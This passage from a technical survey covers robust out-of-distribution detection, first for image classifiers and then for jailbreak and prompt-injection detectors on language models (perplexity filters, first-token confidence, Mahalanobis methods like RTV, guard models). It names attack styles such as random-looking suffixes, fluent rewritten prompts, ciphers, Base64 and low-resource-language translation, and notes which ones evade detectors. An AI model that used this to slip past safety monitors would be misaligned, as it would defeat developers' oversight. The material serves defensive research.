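ProoD, the two-network model by Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein described earlier, avoids certifying the classifier itself. If its second network gives an input a probability q of being in-distribution, then however confident the classifier is, the final confidence over C classes is at most

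q + (1 − q)/C

If interval bounds show that q stays below 0.1 everywhere within ε of an outlier, then with ten classes no attack within ε can raise the confidence above 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19. Only the second network needs tight bounds. The predicted labels stay the same because the model multiplies all the classifier's probabilities by the same number and adds the same amount to each.

### Searching for a lower score nearby

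These methods all require training, but PRO, a post-hoc detector from 2025, works on a model that is already trained. It searches around each input for the small change that lowers the familiarity score the most, and uses that lowest score. If an attack has raised a mushroom's score only at one point, PRO may find a lower score nearby. ODIN does the reverse and changes the input to raise its score. *TriScore* describes PRO as minimising the "OOD score", which is correct only if a high score means familiar.

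*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, from May 2026, tested PRO and proposed a detector called ROSS. It attacked OOD images for 40 steps to raise their scores. These are the average AUROCs for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10:

| Detector | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 57.8% | 25.1% | 3.8% |
| ODIN | 52.6% | 25.9% | 5.6% |
| GEN | 56.9% | 24.1% | 3.5% |
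| PRO, applied to GEN | 73.0% | 41.3% | 10.5% |
| ROSS, applied to GEN | 78.8% | 71.6% | 54.3% |

PRO helps against small changes but helps little at 8/255, probably because the attack can then move the image further than PRO searches. When applied to fDBD, a score that estimates the distance to the class boundaries, PRO even lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 30.4% to 28.4% at 4/255.

The attacks followed the gradient of the base score, so they were detector-aware for MSP and GEN but did not account for the extra steps in PRO and ROSS. The last two rows therefore do not show how PRO or ROSS would perform against an attack on the full detector.

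### Smoothing the score with random noise

ROSS doesn't search in a particular direction. It works as follows:

1. Make 25 copies of the input and add random noise to each, with a standard deviation of 0.1.
2. Compute the base score of every copy and take the median, m.
3. Compute the median distance d of the 25 scores from m, as a measure of their instability.
4. Compare m with S₉₅, the value that 95% of ID validation images exceed. If m is lower, the final score is m.
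5. If m is higher, the final score is S₉₅ + (m − S₉₅) × (1 + λ/d), with λ = 0.05.

An attack usually finds a narrow peak in the score, and random noise moves most copies off it. The few copies that stay on the peak have little effect on the median. Step 5 gives stable inputs a higher final score because scores tend to vary more around OOD images. If S₉₅ is 0.6 and two inputs have a median of 0.7, the one with d = 0.01 gets a final score of 1.2 and the one with d = 0.05 gets 0.8.

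The bonus makes no difference at the thresholds most developers would use. It raises scores only for inputs whose median is already above S₉₅. For any threshold at or below S₉₅, which rejects at most about 5% of ID inputs, ROSS therefore accepts and rejects the same inputs as the median alone. Yet the paper reports that the bonus lowers the average FPR at 95% from 53.8% to 45.8% on CIFAR-10. OpenOOD's reverse convention, in which the threshold is set to detect 95% of OOD images, would explain this drop.

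The noise level sets the balance between clean and attacked performance, as these AUROCs for ROSS applied to GEN show:

| Noise | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 55.7% | 18.9% |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 66.7% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 71.6% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 57.2% | 50.5% |

Raising the noise from the lowest level to 0.1 loses over 6 points on clean data, which the paper calls minimal, and the result at 8/255 is still barely better than guessing. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC at 8/255 was only 43.9%. The classifier's accuracy does not change, since the label can come from the original image. A graphics processor that handles the 25 runs together takes 11.4 milliseconds per image, compared with 9.6 for the MSP.

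The paper also describes a small detector-aware test at 4/255, which used five noisy copies and averaged the gradient over the noise. This attack was weaker than the one on the base score, leaving the AUROC about 3 points higher. The paper argues that averaging helps an attacker only when the noise is much stronger. But an attacker who knows all of ROSS can always use the simpler attack, so the weaker result is better evidence about the new attack than about the detector. The dropout detector that Carlini and Wagner tested also relied on randomness, and it failed once they improved their attack's objective.

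Median smoothing can guarantee a limit on how far an attack raises the score, though the paper reports no such guarantee. If an attack changes an image by an L2 distance r and the noise has standard deviation σ, the new median can't exceed the Φ(r/σ) quantile of the noisy scores around the original image, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On CIFAR-10, an L∞ change of 1/255 allows r to reach 0.22. With σ = 0.1 on the same 0-to-1 scale, the limit is the 98.5th percentile. At 8/255, r can reach 1.74 and the limit is practically the highest possible noisy score, so the guarantee is worthless.

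### Does this protect altered ID images?

GOOD and ProoD limit confidence near outliers, but a cat photograph altered so that the classifier labels it a truck is not near an outlier. ProoD also leaves the wrong label unchanged. The tests of ROSS include altered ID images, but only ones altered to make the detector reject them, so they don't show whether ROSS would catch an ID image that an attack has caused the classifier to mislabel.

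ALOE comes closer because its first step is ordinary adversarial training, which makes the label itself harder to change. Chen and colleagues conclude that images altered slightly to fool the classifier should count as in-distribution, and *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024), a survey of the field, likewise expects a robust detector to pass them on to the classifier. By this standard, the detector has to handle only the altered mushroom and can leave the altered cat to the classifier.

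Keeping confidence low on altered outliers is also easier than keeping labels correct on altered ID images. Bitterwolf and colleagues certified low confidence around many outliers with a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 90.1% accurate. The same bounding technique had produced a classifier with a clean accuracy of only 71.2% when used to certify labels around ID images, at the slightly smaller budget of 2/255. This difference is consistent with Tramèr's theorem, which does not cover inputs without a correct label. A developer can still train for both. When Sehwag and colleagues added altered outliers to adversarial training, the classifier's accuracy on attacked ID images stayed almost the same.

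## Detecting adversarial prompts to language models

A language model reads a text, the *prompt*, and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train the model to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. An attacker can write a prompt that gets around this training (a *jailbreak*) or hide instructions in an email or web page that the model will read (a *prompt injection*). Researchers have adapted several scores from earlier sections to detect such prompts.

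### What changes when the input is text

At each position, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, rather than to each label in a fixed list as an image classifier does. A jailbreak succeeds if the finished answer is one the model should have refused to give, and someone has to judge that, usually with the help of another model.

Attackers also have little reason to keep their changes small, because nobody checks prompts by eye, as Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) point out in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. The paper proposes limiting the attacker's computing budget instead of ε. Without an ε, a reader can run the check based on Tramèr's theorem only if the claim specifies some other distance, such as the number of changed characters.

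What counts as in-distribution is also less clear. Ordinary prompts cover every topic and many languages, and change over time. A plainly worded harmful request could count as in-distribution or out-of-distribution, and the detectors below treat such requests differently.

### Perplexity filters

The simplest score for a prompt is its *perplexity*, which measures how badly a language model predicts the text:

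perplexity = exp(−average of log p_i)

Here p_i is the probability the model assigns to the i-th token, given the tokens before it. If a prompt has four tokens with probability 0.5 each, the average logarithm is −0.69 and the perplexity is 2, equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens at each position. If the four tokens each have probability 0.01, the perplexity is 100. A filter rejects prompts whose perplexity is above a threshold.

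Perplexity replaces the MSP as the basic score. It measures how predictable the input is, rather than how confident a classifier is in its output.

Some automated attacks add a string of random-looking characters to a harmful request. A language model assigns such strings very low probability, so they raise the prompt's perplexity. But a long prompt can dilute the effect. If 80 tokens with a probability of 0.5 come before 20 tokens with a probability of 0.01, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only 4.4. A *windowed* filter computes the perplexity of short stretches separately and uses the highest value, which here is 100.

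Jain and colleagues tested both versions of the filter with five language models. At most 1% of the prompts with random-looking endings passed the first version, and none passed the windowed one. Attackers who took the filter into account did poorly with the methods available in 2023, though stronger methods might do better.

The whole-prompt filter also rejected 6.3% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter rejected 8.9%. The windowed rate ranged from 2.5% to 16% depending on the model. Jain and colleagues call this untenable for a filter that discards prompts, and suggest passing flagged prompts to other defences. They had set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of plain harmful requests. A developer who sets it using ordinary prompts can choose the false-alarm rate directly.

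A later test had fewer false alarms. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report on Google's Gemini models, tested a perplexity filter on emails that might contain hidden instructions. The filter caught between 68% and 90% of attacks written as unreadable text while rejecting at most 1% of ordinary emails. It did poorly against attacks written in readable language.

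Fluent attacks pass perplexity filters because a harmful request can be polite, grammatical and made up of predictable words. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested perplexity on six older open models. Perplexity had an AUROC of between 49% and 53% on one group of hand-written jailbreaks, about the same as guessing. On prompts written in a cipher, the AUROC was below 3%, because their fixed format made them more predictable than ordinary prompts.

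### Why rare languages and code raise false alarms

A token can be improbable because it is random or because the model has seen too little similar text. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which uses perplexity to recognise machine-written text, found that GPT-2, a small model trained mostly on English, gave weaker and less stable probabilities for other languages. A harmless question in a language that is rare in the training data may therefore look as improbable as an attack.

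The Gemini report lists code, web addresses and mathematics as other likely sources of false alarms. Some code is easy to predict, but a web address may contain a long identifier that no model could predict. Even a typo can greatly raise the perplexity of a short text. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports a perplexity of 137 for "This film is good" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd".

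An overall false-alarm rate can hide a filter's failures on small groups of users. Suppose 2% of harmless prompts are in a rare language and the filter rejects all of them. This adds only 2 percentage points to the overall rate, so the filter could still meet a 5% target. A developer should measure false alarms separately for each language and type of content, and may need to set different thresholds for them.

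### Confidence in the first token of the answer

A closer equivalent of the MSP is the probability of the most likely first token of the answer. Chen, Xia and colleagues found that this probability was often lower in their models for jailbreaks than for ordinary prompts. Their detector rejects a prompt if the probability is too low.

They add two steps. The first is temperature scaling, with temperatures between 0 and 2 rather than ODIN's 1000. The second is to put a short instruction, such as "You are a good Assistant", before the prompt, which raises confidence more for ordinary prompts than for jailbreaks. These are the lowest and highest AUROCs across the six models:

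| Attack | Confidence with temperature | With the instruction too |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine-made, natural wording | 5–89% | 75–96% |
| Hand-written, first group | 43–92% | 80–97% |
| Hand-written, second group | 49–92% | 79–95% |
| Cipher | 30–98% | 82–99% |

Temperature scaling helped only a little. With Llama 2 7B, it raised the AUROC for the attacks in the first row from 87.4% to 88.7%, while the instruction alone raised it to 94.4%. The AUROC of 5% in the table means that another model was nearly always more confident on the attacks than on ordinary prompts, much as image classifiers are after a PGD attack.

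Low confidence is also a weaker sign of an unfamiliar input in a language model than in a classifier. A poem can start with many different words, so the model may give each a low probability even when the request is familiar. The detector's AUROC on one model fell to 48% against an attacker who knew the detector.

### Distance between activations

Feature-space distances apply more directly to language models. Each layer of a language model produces a list of activations for every token. Most detectors use a layer near the middle of the network and the last token of the prompt, because that token's activations can reflect everything before it.

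Prompts have no class labels, so a developer has to decide what to measure the distance from. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) includes a Mahalanobis detector with a single mean for all safe prompts, as in the marginal distance described earlier. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) instead fits a mean and a covariance matrix to each known source of prompts.

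The activations may have 4,096 dimensions, far too many for a reliable covariance matrix from a few hundred prompts. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* therefore keeps at most 32 directions, chosen by principal component analysis. It then compares a new prompt's distance with those of n held-out prompts from the same source:

p = (1 + number of held-out prompts at least as far away) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 99 held-out prompts are at least as far away as the new one, p is 5/100, or 5%. Rejecting prompts with p at or below 5% keeps the false-alarm rate for that source at or below 5%, as long as new prompts from it resemble the held-out ones.

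### A Mahalanobis detector in detail

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, reduce the activations to just 15 numbers. Their detector, RTV, relies on the *refusal direction*, the direction in a layer's activations that separates harmful from harmless requests. It works as follows:

1. Collect 100 harmless prompts and 100 openly harmful ones. The detector needs no jailbreaks.
2. At each of three layers (18, 25 and 32 of Llama-3-8B), subtract the average activations of one group from those of the other to get the refusal direction.
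3. For each prompt, compute the cosine of the angle between this direction and the activations of each of the last five tokens. Three layers and five tokens give 15 cosines.
4. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of these cosines for the harmless prompts, and again for the harmful ones.
5. Score a new prompt by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearer of the two means, and reject it if the distance is above the threshold.

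The detector treats openly harmful prompts as familiar, because the model's training should make it refuse them. It looks for prompts that resemble neither these nor harmless prompts. The jailbreaks that Derya and Sunar studied had cosines close to zero, between the mostly positive values of harmless prompts and the negative values of harmful ones.

A covariance matrix for 15 features has 120 distinct entries, which is a lot to estimate from 100 prompts. Derya and Sunar use the *Ledoit-Wolf* method, which mixes the measured matrix with a simple one that gives every feature the average variance and has no correlations. It computes the proportions from the data. With 10 prompts per group, the estimate was still unreliable and the detector caught 79% of jailbreaks, but with 20 or more it caught at least 97%.

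The main test used 100 new harmless prompts, 100 new harmful ones and 164 jailbreaks. The median distance was 2.7 for both the harmless and the harmful prompts and 7.1 for the jailbreaks, and the AUROC was 99.5%. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector caught all 164 jailbreaks. At 1%, it caught 133, or 81%. The 81% figure is less certain because a 1% false-alarm rate on the 200 prompts that weren't jailbreaks is only two false alarms.

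With a threshold of 4.71, the detector rejected 7% of the harmless prompts and 3% of the harmful ones. These rates average exactly 5% because Derya and Sunar set the threshold on the test prompts in this experiment, so the rates do not show how many new prompts the detector would reject. The harmless prompts also came from the same dataset as the reference data, whereas users of a real system would send more varied prompts.

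The 164 jailbreaks were designed to evade an earlier detector, JBShield, and did not take RTV into account. Derya and Sunar also tested nine standard attacks, with 50 prompts each. The table gives the detection accuracy for five of them:

| Attack | JBShield | RTV |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random-looking ending (GCG) | 98% | 88% |
| Machine-made, natural wording (AutoDAN) | 97% | 72% |
| Fluent, rewritten by a language model (PAIR) | 77% | 58% |
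| Translated into Zulu | 99% | 100% |
| Encoded as Base64 | 97% | 100% |

JBShield was given 30 examples of each attack, while RTV was given none. RTV performed worst on the fluent attacks, as perplexity filters do. Derya and Sunar explain that these prompts produce activations close to those of harmless prompts.

The test included no harmless prompts in Zulu or Base64, so the detector may have achieved the perfect scores in the last two rows simply by reacting to the unusual language or format.

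When attackers knew everything about RTV, 7% of their attacks succeeded, and the attacks took about 13 times the usual computation. RTV has not been tested against attackers with a different kind of access to the model, who have evaded other Mahalanobis detectors. All the results are for one model, and a developer using another would have to choose new layers.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as harmful

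A detector fitted only to safe prompts can wrongly flag any new kind of prompt as an attack. Hua, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, show that tests can easily miss this problem in detectors for models that accept both images and text. When all the harmless inputs came from one dataset, a plain Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of 99.4%. JailDAM, an earlier detector also trained only on harmless inputs, reached 91% in a similar test. When they added kinds of harmless inputs absent from its training data, such as questions about medical images, JailDAM's AUROC fell to 71%.

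Their remedy is to measure two distances, one to the nearest group of harmless inputs and one to the nearest group of known attacks, and to subtract the second from the first. An unfamiliar harmless input is far from both, so its score stays moderate. These are their results for two models, using the layer with the highest AUROC for each score:

| Model | Score | AUROC | Attacks caught | False alarms |
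| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA | Mahalanobis | 98.6% | 97.2% | 15.2% |
| LLaVA | nearest neighbours | 97.7% | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Mahalanobis | 98.1% | 98.2% | 24.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | nearest neighbours | 96.3% | 96.1% | 17.8% |

The false-alarm rates are high for such good AUROCs. Hua and colleagues set the threshold using data from the training sources, and it did not work as well on the test inputs. They suggest choosing a threshold with a false-alarm rate below 1%, but do not report how many attacks the detectors would then catch. The detectors also missed attacks spread over several turns of a conversation until they had 5 to 10 examples to learn from. They add at most 5.5% to the time the model needs to read the input.

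Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about learning from safe text alone in *Trust The Typical*. They measure distances between *embeddings*, numerical summaries of texts produced by separate models. In a comparison of 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 94.4%, against 73.3% for the Euclidean distance. Their full detector combines several nearest-neighbour measures. When set to catch 95% of the harmful texts in OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, it rejected 2.0% of the safe ones, compared with 75.2% for the best of the other methods they tested.

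But the safe texts in this test were instructions to an assistant, so the detector may have been separating instructions from tweets. The same doubt applies to their results in more than 14 languages if the safe prompts were all in English. Ganguly and colleagues argue that adversarial prompts are out-of-distribution by definition because they must depart from natural language. RTV's 58% on fluent attacks is evidence against this claim.

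Some newer detectors take more than one measurement. *TrajGuard* (2026) tracks the Mahalanobis distance to harmless prompts while the model writes its answer, so it can react to a jailbreak that looked ordinary at first. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) follows how a prompt's nearest harmless neighbours change from layer to layer.

Developers can also add these scores to a *guard model*, a classifier trained to recognise harmful prompts and answers. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, using seven sets of failures that differed from the guard model's training data. Adding perplexity and the Mahalanobis distance raised the share of failures caught from 39% to 45%, a bigger improvement than they got from a guard model with 20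 times as many parameters.
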